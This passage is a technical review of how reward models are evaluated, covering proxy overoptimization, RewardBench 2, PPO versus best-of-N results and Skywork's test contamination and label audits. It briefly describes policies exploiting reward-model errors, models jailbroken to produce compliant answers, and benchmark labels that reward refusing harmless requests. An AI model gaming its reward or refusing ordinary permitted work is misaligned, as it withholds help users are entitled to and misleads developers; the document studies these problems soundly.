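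The optimizer and any KL penalty also affect how much scale matters. Gao and colleagues expected rescaling to have little or no effect on their PPO runs, because their optimizer, Adam, adjusts for the size of the updates. A KL penalty makes scale matter more, because multiplying every score by ten shifts the balance between score and penalty as much as dividing the penalty's weight by ten.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so none of this affects it. A and B both pick the best answer whenever it is among the N candidates. They differ only when the best answer is missing and both of the others are present, in which case A picks the better one. With four random draws from the three answers, this happens about 17% of the time. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, however close together its scores are.

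Reward models that perform similarly with best-of-N may therefore perform differently with PPO. For example, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared a standard Bradley-Terry proxy with two alternatives, using the reward model UltraRM-13B as the gold model. All three performed similarly with best-of-N, but the two alternatives soon deteriorated under PPO, which the paper attributes to the policy exploiting their errors.

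### Errors that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same p × (r − mean r) rule to identify which scoring errors are harmful. An error on an answer the policy almost never writes has little effect, because p is close to zero. An error on an answer that scores below the policy's average is usually harmless too, since training makes that answer less likely. The familiar harmful error is a high score for a bad answer.

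Their more surprising result is that an error can speed up training. Suppose the best answer deserves a score of 1 and has a probability of 1%, an adequate answer deserves 0.8 and has 93%, and bad answers deserve −1 and share the remaining 6%. With correct scores, the average score is 0.694. Each answer's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its score and the average: 0.93 × 0.106 = 0.099 for the adequate answer and 0.01 × 0.306 = 0.003 for the best. The adequate answer's logit grows so much faster that the best answer's probability falls at first.

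If a reward model wrongly scores the adequate answer −1, the average drops to −0.98, and the logit of the best answer grows at 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020, more than six times as fast as before. The adequate answer no longer gains. Shang and colleagues prove that, with correct scores, a policy can be stuck on the adequate answer for an arbitrarily long time if the best one starts out rare enough. The reward variance collapses once the policy writes almost nothing but the adequate answer. Low variance at the start is not the cause, because in this example the correct scores start with the higher variance (0.18 against 0.04).

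They also tested the idea on tasks that need no gold model. Each prompt asked for a response that met two constraints, such as starting with a verb, and a program checked both. When the policy already met one constraint far more often than the other, giving half credit for each sometimes taught it only the easier one. Giving credit only for meeting both could then teach it both, though in some cases partial credit worked better.

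### Harm-aware accuracy

Ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version that ignores some errors unlikely to do damage. A reward model passes a comparison if

highest rejected score < the larger of (chosen score, policy's average score).

Suppose the chosen answer scores 0.2 and the rejected one 0.3, while the policy's answers to that prompt average 0.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a failure, but harm-aware accuracy counts it as a pass because both answers score below that average and training would normally make both less likely.

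To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM as the gold model. Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better with the gain in gold score than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually lost less of the possible gain. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help.

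Prediction was still poor after the improvement, with all correlations below 0.4 and some negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.55 to be significant at the 5% level, so none of these correlations alone shows that either kind of accuracy is predictive. The better evidence for the harm-aware version is that it usually did better across different language models, and that the trend was similar with another gold model, another set of prompts and a GPT model as the judge.

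Harm-aware accuracy can also be too lenient. If a policy writes much better answers than those in the test set, nearly every test answer will score below the policy's average, and a reward model will pass whether or not it orders those answers correctly. The measure also has to be recomputed for each policy. Shang and colleagues name two problems it leaves unsolved: a ranking shows only which answer is better, not by how much, and test sets often lack the kinds of prompts and answers that arise in training.

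### How far a gold model can stand in for people

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation covers only the gap between the proxy and its labels and leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want. If annotators choose an answer that merely looks right, a policy can learn to write such answers without any drop in the gold score.

Gold models and proxies may also share mistakes. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 models, and Wen and colleagues started all ten of theirs from the same chat model. If both reward models overrate long answers, the simulation will count longer answers as an improvement, and overoptimization will look milder than it would to a human reader. Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both rely on ArmoRM, which did barely better than the length-only scorer at matching Chatbot Arena votes. A gain in ArmoRM's score is therefore weak evidence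 that Chatbot Arena users would have noticed an improvement.

Human labels are also noisier than the proxy's training labels, which always agree with the gold score in most of these experiments. Aouad and colleagues also tried drawing labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them. Peak quality still grew with the amount of data in much the same way, though the fit was slightly looser. Such random noise is easier to average out than annotators' shared biases, and they leave tests with real human preferences to future work.

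The proofs about reward variance hold for any definition of quality, including a human one, so their conclusion that perfect accuracy cannot guarantee fast training does not depend on how closely the gold model resembles a person. The measured correlations are less certain. In an additional check with publicly available reward models, Wen and colleagues compared RewardBench accuracy with the quality of best-of-32 answers as judged by GPT-4o. They again found a positive relationship and uneven results at similar accuracy. However, the correlations of 0.75 and 0.61 are for their ten reward models and may be quite different for others.

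A single gold score is a particular problem for safety. RewardBench results showed that UltraRM-13B, the gold model in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, tends to prefer answers that comply with harmful requests. In a simulation that treats its scores as the truth, a proxy that taught the policy to refuse such requests would appear to make the policy worse.

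## RewardBench 2, best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning

The simulations treat one reward model's scores as the truth. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, most of them at Ai2, instead checked reward models against ordinary tests of what a policy can do. Their 2025 paper, *RewardBench 2* (ICLR 2026), introduces a harder successor to RewardBench and compares reward models' scores on it with best-of-N results for 113 models and PPO results for 17.

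Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, since most prompts now have one right answer and three wrong ones.

### Six domains and the scoring of Ties

| Domain | Prompts | Right answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | is accurate | contain errors, often small ones |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | obeys an added rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | break the rule |
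| Math | 183 | is correct | are incorrect |
| Safety | 450 | declines all or part of the request | comply |
| Focus | 495 | answers the question | answer a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | any of several correct answers | are incorrect |

About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are real users' questions from an unreleased part of WildChat. The Safety prompts come from CoCoNot, an existing collection of requests that a chat model should not simply fulfil, and Malik and colleagues wrote the Ties prompts themselves. They checked their prompts against 20 widely used tests of chat models and found no overlap. This makes the comparison with downstream results fairer, because a reward model cannot do well on both just by having seen the same questions.

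RewardBench 2 labels answers differently depending on the domain. For Factuality, two language models judged which answer was accurate, and RewardBench 2 dropped the roughly 30% of cases where they disagreed. For Precise Instruction Following, a program checks whether each answer follows the rule, and all four answers come from the same language model, so a reward model gains little by recognising a stronger model's writing. For Math, the most common answer from several models was taken as correct, and researchers then checked every set by hand.

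Ties tests whether a reward model treats equally good answers alike. One prompt asks for a color of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model scores "red" 5.0, "blue" 4.6 and "green" 4.2, and the wrong answer "brown" 3.9. Every right answer beats the wrong one, but the right answers are spread over 0.8 and the lowest of them is only 0.3 above "brown". This model would earn credit for accuracy but not for margins. A model that scored the same answers 4.9, 4.8, 4.7 and 2.0 would earn both. PPO with the first model would teach the policy to favor "red" over "green" more strongly than "green" over "brown". Ties is the only domain that accounts for the distances between scores, which also determine reward variance.

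Each domain makes up one sixth of the overall score, so one prompt in Precise Instruction Following counts about three times as much as one in Focus. An overall score of 84 has a standard error of about 1.1 points, if Ties is treated as ordinary accuracy. By Wang's rule of thumb, a lead of less than about 2 points could be luck.

### The leading scores

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest score in the paper, 84.1. It also has the highest of the official leaderboard scores that *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reprinted in May 2026. Two systems built from untrained LLM judges have since scored higher. In the first, from Weng and colleagues, a language model writes a list of criteria for each prompt, along with small programs that check explicit rules, before it sees any answers. The second, OpenRS, from *Open Rubric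 System* (2026), first looks for the differences between two answers and then writes criteria for judging them.

| Model | Overall | Safety | Precise Instruction Following | Focus | Factuality | Math | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRS with Qwen3-235B-A22B | 90.7 | 95.6 | 73.5 | 86.8 | 97.0 | 92.0 | 99.0 |
| Weng and colleagues' system with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 85.1 | 92.2 | 71.0 | 82.7 | 79.5 | 88.1 | 97.3 |
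| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 96.7 | 66.3 | 98.4 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B (LLM judge) | 82.1 | 91.3 | 54.4 | 96.8 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (LLM judge) | 79.5 | 88.1 | 61.9 | 80.5 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 94.0 | 50.0 | 96.4 | 79.9 | 77.0 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (LLM judge) | 76.5 | 89.5 | 41.9 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 83.7 |
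| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | 94.2 | 40.3 | 93.2 | 73.7 | 70.5 | 82.6 |

OpenRS leads the best Skywork model by 6.6 points overall and by 4.3 points without Ties. Scores on Ties may not be comparable between a judge that compares answers and a reward model that scores each one separately. The general chat models in the table also had a small advantage, because Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting them, picking the best of four answers and rating each answer from 1 to 10, and reported whichever worked better.

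A Stanford University database with results for 188 models lists *RewardBench 2* as not yet saturated. The average score fits that description, but Safety is much closer to saturation. The 21 best models in the paper score between 88.1 and 96.9% on Safety, and the best Skywork model is wrong on about 15 of the 450 prompts. On Precise Instruction Following, the same 21 models score between 35.0 and 66.3%, with a median of 45.0%. Differences between models in that domain are also uncertain, because with 160 prompts each score has a standard error of almost 4 points.

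Checking rules by program helps on Precise Instruction Following. The judge that Weng and colleagues used scored 61.8% alone and 71.0% with the written criteria and programs. A program also produced the labels, so such a system has an advantage here that it would not have on a vaguer request.

### A Safety score that refusals can earn

The RewardBench 2 paper describes the Safety domain as a test of whether reward models "correctly comply with or refuse" requests, but its appendix and data description show that every set contains one answer that does not comply and three that do. A reward model that always preferred the refusal would score close to 100%, and one that always preferred compliance close to 0%. On the original RewardBench, the model that always preferred refusal would have scored 66.2%.

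A reward model that always prefers refusals might score slightly below 100% because the CoCoNot guidelines accept partial refusals where appropriate. The right answer may then help with part of the request, and a model that recognised only standard refusal phrases could miss it. The other domains are unlikely to reveal a bias towards refusing, since they mostly compare one attempt at an answer with another.

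A Safety score of 97% shows that a reward model prefers refusals where CoCoNot calls for them, but not whether it also prefers refusing harmless requests. A developer needs a second test for that, such as RM-Bench. It has 284 prompts where refusing is right and 157 where answering is right, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), and reports results for the two kinds separately.

The wrong answers may also be easy to recognise. Most newer language models decline these requests, so Malik and colleagues had to get the wrong, compliant answers from older, smaller or deliberately unrestricted models, or by using system prompts to jailbreak better ones. They tried to avoid disputed cases by leaving out some categories, such as requests about subjective matters, and checked every set by hand. Some labels still depend on a developer's policy. One prompt asks for a guide to making a tattoo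 gun at home, and the answer labelled correct is a refusal that mentions infections and scarring. Another developer might prefer a guide with safety advice.

Low Safety scores are more informative than high ones, and an average can hide them. *VERA* (2026) describes LLM judges adapted with public judgments and Chatbot Arena preferences. After adaptation, an 8-billion-parameter judge's Safety score fell from 81.4% to 50.4%, while its average over the domains fell only from 66.9% to 65.2%. For a 14-billion-parameter judge, Safety fell from 81.1% to 57.3% and the average rose slightly. The reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes was similarly weak on RM-Bench's harmful requests.

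An evaluator can be better than another at judging instruction following but worse at judging safety. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), an LLM judge with learned criteria scored 81.9% on Precise Instruction Following, compared with 64.1% for a Skywork reward model. On Safety, the judge scored 72.4% and the Skywork model 96.7%. According to the paper, Skywork's developers had trained their model on preference data made specifically for safety.

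Malik and colleagues saw a similar effect of training data in their own reward models. They started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 language model trained to follow instructions but not yet on preferences. The best reward model trained on Ai2's 270,000 Tülu pairs scored 74.3% on Factuality and 81.1% on Safety. With Skywork's 80,000 pairs, the scores were 62.9% and 88.0%. Training on both sets gave 73.3% on Factuality, one point below the Tülu result, and 89.8% on Safety, higher than with either set alone.

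### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

For the best-of-N test, Tülu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests, and each of the 113 reward models selected one. The average quality of the selected answers correlated at 0.87 with the overall score on RewardBench 2. Factuality was the most predictive domain, while Math was especially good at predicting results in mathematics and programming. This suggests that a developer can look up the domain closest to the intended use.

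The 113 models cover a wide range of quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The paper lists best-of-16 results for the 17 reward models also used for PPO. The researchers deliberately trained three of these on reversed labels. The correlation is about 0.9 across all 17 models, but falls to about 0.65 without those three. The benchmark is therefore better at identifying bad reward models than at ranking good ones, although 14 models are too few for a precise estimate.

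None of the seven tests measures safety. Five cover mathematics, programming, reasoning and factual knowledge, and a sixth, IFEval, checks whether answers follow explicit instructions. Only the seventh, AlpacaEval 2, tests open-ended chat. The 0.87 therefore mainly reflects tasks with checkable answers, and it is not evidence that the Safety domain predicts safe behaviour.

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) offers a small independent check on open-ended chat, because five of the reward models it tested also have RewardBench 2 scores. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 75.8 and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores 73.1. *Open Rubric System* lists scores of 66.5 for ArmoRM, 64.8 for OffsetBias and 56.3 for InternLM2-20B-Reward. Frick and colleagues trained chat models with the four highest-scoring reward models, and these chat models finished in the reverse order in Chatbot Arena users' votes,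 though the two Skywork models were practically tied. InternLM2-20B-Reward, which had the lowest score, also did badly in the votes. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no sign that a higher RewardBench 2 score leads to more votes after DPO.

### Seventeen PPO runs

Malik and colleagues then used PPO to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models. They took the training prompts from the Tülu preference data and averaged each policy's results over nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1, and an Ai2 model trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. The last two columns of the table average different tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

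| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from a Tülu model on data including Tülu pairs | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, with reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained from a Tülu model on Skywork pairs only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

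The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, but their policies all ended up within 1.2 points of one another. The lowest-scoring reward model produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the highest-scoring one produced a policy that scored 59.8. Differences this small could easily be chance, since two of the nine reward models have the same starting model, training data and listed settings, and their policies still differ by 0.8 points.

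The benchmark did identify very bad reward models. One scored 6.1, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and PPO with it lowered the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. Above a score of about 50, reward models with higher scores brought no visible gain.

RewardBench 2 reports its training runs in a way that may have made the good reward models look more alike. For each run, it gives the best checkpoint (saved version of the policy) across several training settings, so a policy that reached 60 and then collapsed through overoptimization would look the same as one that stayed at 60. The paper also doesn't name the nine tasks it averages, so the results can't be used as evidence about safety. The average can also hide opposite changes on individual tasks.

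### A match between reward model and policy

The three reward models trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and picked the best answers in the best-of-16 test. But the policies trained against them with PPO were barely better than the starting policy. Excluding the three models with reversed labels, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.7. The correlation is negative because the mismatched reward models happened to be the high-scoring ones, so it does not mean that higher accuracy makes PPO results worse.

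Some runs differ in only one listed setting, which helps separate the causes. With the same Tülu pairs, learning rate and single pass through the data, two reward models trained from Tülu 3 8B SFT gave policies scoring 59.5 and 60.3, while one trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave 56.4. Changing the starting model therefore lowered the score by 3 to 4 points. Keeping the Tülu starting model but replacing the Tülu pairs with Skywork's lowered it by 1 to 2 points, to 58.5. This second drop is close to the variation between runs, since two Llama-based reward models with identical listed settings gave policies 1.3 points apart.

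Two models can be mismatched even when they share a base model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B SFT were both trained from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. The gap remained when the researchers reduced the KL penalty. Scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE also failed to predict the PPO results, so the problem is not specific to RewardBench 2.

Malik and colleagues don't establish why the match matters. They cite the work on reward variance, which depends on both the policy and the reward model. They also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text written by the language model they started from or by related models. A reward model that favours Llama's answers might therefore train a Tülu policy to write in a style that doesn't improve its results, but they did not test this.

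Other training methods do not always cause this loss. In PPE, training the Llama policy with InternLM2-7B-Reward, which comes from a different model family, still raised the policy's Arena score by 26 points. Frick and colleagues used DPO on answers the policy had already written, which is closer to best-of-N than to PPO.

### Copying the recipe instead of the checkpoint

Malik and colleagues advise developers who use PPO to "take the recipe" of a top-scoring reward model, meaning its preference data and training settings, instead of downloading the finished model. A developer would apply the recipe to a language model from the same lineage as the policy and make sure the preference data cover the kind of prompts used in PPO. For best-of-N, the downloaded model may be good enough. Nathan Lambert, one of the benchmark's creators, says in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*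 that developers can choose the best model for their domain when they select answers or filter data.

The experiments support the second half of this advice more than the first. Among the nine matched reward models, a recipe with a high benchmark score produced no better policy than one with a mediocre score. Most of the benefit came from starting with the right language model. Training one's own reward model also takes more work than downloading one, and the evidence that it helps comes from five mismatched runs with a single 8-billion-parameter policy.

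### Rufus-Air and a downloaded reward model

Amazon researchers took the opposite course with a much larger policy. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes training GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, in eight stages. The last stage is RLHF against Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which the researchers downloaded and used unchanged. This reward model is from the Qwen family, a different model family from the policy's.

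They trained with GRPO on 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, without using the dataset's answers or labels. Earlier stages had made the policy's answers longer without making them correspondingly more useful, so they added a length penalty that lowers an overlong answer's score only if that score is positive.

The table shows win rates (in percent) on Arena-Hard v2, where an LLM judge compares the policy's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4.

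| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 83.06 | 38.56 |
| After RLHF | 89.05 | 52.97 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, the original developer's chat version | 55.0 | 60.3 |

RLHF raised both win rates, although the policy still trails the original developer's version in creative writing. Results on the other tests that Chang and colleagues monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. They also tracked the Skywork score on Arena-Hard prompts during training. If they used this score to choose a checkpoint, the gains would be slightly overstated.

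The gains show that a mismatched reward model can still be useful, but they do not contradict the PPO experiments. None of the five mismatched reward models in those experiments lowered the task average below its starting point either, and they might have improved open-ended chat without changing that average much. Chang and colleagues did not train a matched reward model for comparison, and one might have worked even better. They also used a different algorithm, a length penalty and a policy that had already been through seven stages of training.

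Their failed attempts show how much the result depended on the prompts. Training on HH-RLHF before removing examples with empty or broken responses made the policy noticeably worse at coding and following instructions. With prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts with complex instructions were unsuitable because the reward model could not reliably detect whether an answer followed the instructions, which fits its score of 50.0% on Precise Instruction Following.

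Chang and colleagues wanted this stage to make answers harmless as well as concise and helpful, because no earlier stage had checked final answers for harmful content. They report no safety benchmark results from before or after the stage. The reward model's 94.0% on the Safety domain is not a substitute for those results, because that domain does not test for needless refusals.

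## Skywork-Reward, leaked test prompts and wrong labels

The reward model that Amazon's researchers downloaded for Rufus-Air comes from Skywork AI, part of the company Kunlun. Skywork's reward models led the RewardBench leaderboard in 2024, and one of them has the highest score in the RewardBench 2 paper. Those scores are harder to interpret because the 2024 models' training data turned out to contain prompts that resemble RewardBench's, and a 2025 model's choices often match test labels that appear to be wrong.

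### Matching prompts in the 2024 training data

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes two reward models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, trained on about 82,000 preference pairs from public datasets. Nearly three quarters of the pairs came from Magpie, a collection in which Llama models wrote the prompts and answers, and ArmoRM's scores were used to pick the better answer. In October 2024 the larger model ranked first on RewardBench with 93.8, and the smaller was seventh with 92.5.

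The safety pairs came from WildGuardMix, which has refusals and full answers to both harmful and harmless prompts. Adding all of its adversarial pairs, whose prompts try to get around safety rules, lowered general accuracy more than it improved safety. Liu and colleagues therefore kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of the reward model already ranked correctly. This improved safety with little loss in other areas, but the final model never trained on the adversarial pairs that the earlier version got wrong.

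While the Skywork-Reward team was writing its paper, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 prompts in Magpie Ultra might overlap with RewardBench. Llama 3.1 405B generated that part of Magpie, and the RewardBench team suspected that the model had been trained on RewardBench prompts.

A common check for such overlap is n-gram matching. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and a program looks for runs that occur in both the training data and the test. For example, "Write a short story about a dragon who runs a library" and "Write a short story about a dragon and its egg" share a run of seven words, so they match at n = 7 although they are different requests. The method also misses test prompts that someone has reworded. The RewardBench team's script, which looks for runs of 7 to 13 words, gave these counts:

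| Training set | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts that match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, before cleaning | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, after cleaning | 460 | 445 |

Preference 700K and Nectar are public collections that other developers have used to train reward models, so the problem was not limited to Skywork. The cleaning removed matching pairs only from Magpie Ultra. It cut the number of matching training prompts by 92%, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by only 32%, because the rest still matched prompts in other parts of the data.

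Liu and colleagues then retrained both models on the cleaned data, and both averages rose:

| Model | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 → 93.1 | 95.8 → 94.7 | 87.3 → 88.4 | 90.6 → 92.7 | 96.2 → 96.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 → 94.3 | 95.8 → 96.1 | 91.4 → 89.9 | 92.0 → 93.0 | 96.1 → 98.1 |

They write that scores rose in every category except Chat, but this is true only of the smaller model. The larger one improved on Chat and got worse on Chat Hard. The gains of 0.5 and 0.6 points are about one standard error, so the safest conclusion is that cleaning did no visible harm. Removing every pair with a matching prompt, including those outside Magpie Ultra, gave almost the same scores.

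These results are good evidence that the matching pairs had not inflated the scores. A leaked prompt is much less useful than a leaked label, and in Magpie Ultra, Llama wrote the answers and ArmoRM chose between them. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs favored different qualities from those RewardBench favors. Preference 700K also suggests that matching prompts alone bring little advantage. It matched more RewardBench prompts than the Skywork data did, yet a reward model trained on it from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored only 86.9.

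The retraining cannot rule out leakage that n-gram matching misses, such as reworded prompts. It also used the same starting models. If Llama 3.1 405B saw RewardBench prompts in training, the smaller Llama model behind Skywork's 8B reward model may have seen them too.

Developers can also overfit to a test even when none of its prompts have leaked, by repeatedly changing their training data and keeping the version that scores best. After releasing the models, Liu and colleagues filtered the data further, which raised the scores to 96.8 and 95.5. They did not release these versions, partly because they could not tell whether the higher scores came from overfitting or from better judgment.

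### Forty million pairs for Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data. They also warn that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not consistently improve results on newer tests. For their second generation of models, they collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking the labels in two stages.

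In the first stage, human annotators verified a small set of pairs, using search engines for factual claims and language models to run code. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models, tested it on the human-verified pairs, and looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice, the number of new pairs to retrieve was

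k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise 8(1 − p), rounded up.

Each pair that the reward model ranked wrongly brought in eight similar pairs. A pair it ranked correctly brought in four if its confidence was low (p = 0.6) and one if it was high (p = 0.95). Language models labelled the new pairs, using similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds the set had grown to about a million pairs.

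The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without people. One filter kept a pair if its label matched the judgment of the best reward model so far; otherwise, language models judged the pair again. Another filter kept a pair only if its label matched the judgment of a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs, and also that of the best reward model, the language models, or both.

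Human checking made the biggest difference in the researchers' own comparisons. Starting from the 2024 data, they raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points when they filtered new pairs with language models alone, and by 2.3 points when they used human filtering. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought no improvement over the starting model.

The table compares three of the resulting models with INF-ORM, the best earlier open reward model by average score. The "40M" version was also trained on the 14 million rejected pairs, with their labels reversed. JudgeBench consists of correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions.

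| Benchmark | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | V2-Qwen3-8B | V2-Llama-3.1-8B | V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 93.7 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| PPE, human votes | 64.2 | 70.6 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| PPE, correctness | 64.4 | 75.1 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| RMB | 70.5 | 81.2 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 82.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| JudgeBench | 70.2 | 73.4 | 80.0 | 83.4 |

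On RMB's lists, V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.3% for helpfulness and 82.8% for harmlessness, compared with 63.9% and 68.2% for GPT-4o. A single reward model can therefore lead on both, contrary to what Zhou and colleagues concluded from 2024 models.

Some of these gains are surprisingly large. On PPE's human votes, V2-Llama-3.1-8B beats the best result in the PPE paper by almost 9 points. It also beats V2-Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size, by 6.7 points on those votes and 10.2 on RM-Bench. Better curation alone cannot explain the gap between these two models, because both trained on the same 26 million pairs.

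### How Land and Bikel find wrong labels

Land and Bikel, of the AI company Writer, examined the labels behind such scores. Land also co-authored RewardBench 2, one of the tests they audited. They collected the answers of 114 models, six of them reward models, to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks compare answers by quality (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench), and three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics.

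For example, one RewardBench prompt asks for a Rust function that averages the integers from n to m and rounds to the nearest whole number. The answer labelled correct computes (m + n) / 2, but Rust drops the fraction when it divides integers, so for 2 and 5 the result is 3 instead of 4. The answer labelled wrong computes (m + n + 1) / 2 and gets 4. A weak model that cannot follow the code will match the label about half the time by chance, while a strong model will detect the mistake and pick the answer labelled wrong. On a hard item with a correct label, stronger models match the label more often.

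Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, describes such patterns with a curve. The probability that a model matches the label is

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the curve changes. The value c is the probability for very weak models and d is the probability for very strong ones. With c = 0.5 and d = 1, the curve rises from 50% to 100% as ability grows. With d = 0 it falls from 50% to 0%.

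Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and let a, b and c adjust each time. Their indicator is

Δ = average log-likelihood with d = 0 − average log-likelihood with d = 1.

A positive Δ means the falling curve fits better, so the label is suspect. For the Rust item, Δ is 0.256, so the falling curve makes the models' actual choices about 29% more probable per model. To keep wrong labels from distorting the ability estimates, the researchers based those estimates on 16,300 items where the results broadly followed the models' overall performance.

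The indicator flagged 874 items, about 5% of those it could be applied to. Among the 200 most suspicious, excluding items where either answer was acceptable, 95% had wrong labels. Of all 874, 81% had either a wrong label or no clearly better answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

GPT-5.4 made the judgments used for these percentages after reading other models' arguments for and against each label, so it may share the biases of the strong models used in the indicator. The researchers also read every item with Δ above 0.05, except those in GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The indicator flagged six GPQA items whose answers experts had verified, probably because strong models chose the same plausible wrong option. A flagged label therefore needs to be checked before it is changed. Many wrong labels can also be found without the formula, since ranking items by how often the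 ten strongest models rejected the label gave 91.5% precision in the top 200.

### Where the wrong labels come from

Many of the errors come from mechanical labelling rules, such as the one behind RM-Bench's one-sentence "correct" answers. In the Rust example, the builders relied on unit tests that included no input where rounding matters. Choosing the stronger chat model's answer produced errors in RewardBench's Chat section. In one example, the user asks the model to describe its emotions as a climber on the summit of Mount Everest. The chosen answer begins by explaining that an AI has no emotions, while the rejected one plays the role as requested.

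Other errors come from older datasets. One problem asks how far a hawk's prey travels after the hawk drops it, and the correct answer is 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a multiple-choice question and marked 198.7 as correct. JudgeBench copied that answer, so both answers in its pair are wrong, but one is labelled correct. A third group of flagged items has no single best answer, such as a pair of equally reasonable slogans for an environmental charity.

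All the wrong labels that Land and Bikel found among the flagged items in RewardBench's Safety section favour refusing a harmless request. In one, a user wants help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence. The chosen answer refuses, while the rejected one supplies a template and recommends a lawyer. RewardBench 2's Safety domain has a similar case, in which the chosen answer refuses on copyright grounds to write a *Game of Thrones* script. A reward model that prefers needless refusals gains points on both items.

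The indicator flagged 4% of RewardBench's Safety items and 7% of RewardBench 2's, but 21% of the items in RewardBench 2's Precise Instruction Following domain. If all those flags are right, even a perfect judge would score about 79% in that domain, so some of the low scores may be due to the test.

### Agreement with labels that strong models reject

A reward model that judges quality well should often disagree with wrong labels. On flagged items from the four tests of answer quality, the other reward models matched the label 38% of the time, but Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B matched it 78% of the time. This gap did not appear on the multiple-choice tests.

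Land and Bikel leave open two explanations. Test items may have entered the training data by accident, since Skywork drew on the same kinds of public datasets as the benchmarks. The developers may also have overfitted to the benchmarks, for instance by choosing models with high scores or by training on synthetic data shaped by public tests. Skywork has not released the V2 training data, so outsiders cannot check it for test items. Land and Bikel also note that a model may agree with wrong labels because it has learned the same labelling habits as the test's builders, so they call high agreement a warning sign rather than proof.

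The benchmark results fit either explanation but are not conclusive. V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads INF-ORM by 13 to 19 points on PPE, RMB and RM-Bench, which were all public while Skywork was developing its model. On RewardBench 2, which came out too late for the early experiments, the lead is 7.6 points. If leakage or overfitting had inflated the lead, it should be smaller on a newer test, but the tests also differ in what they measure.

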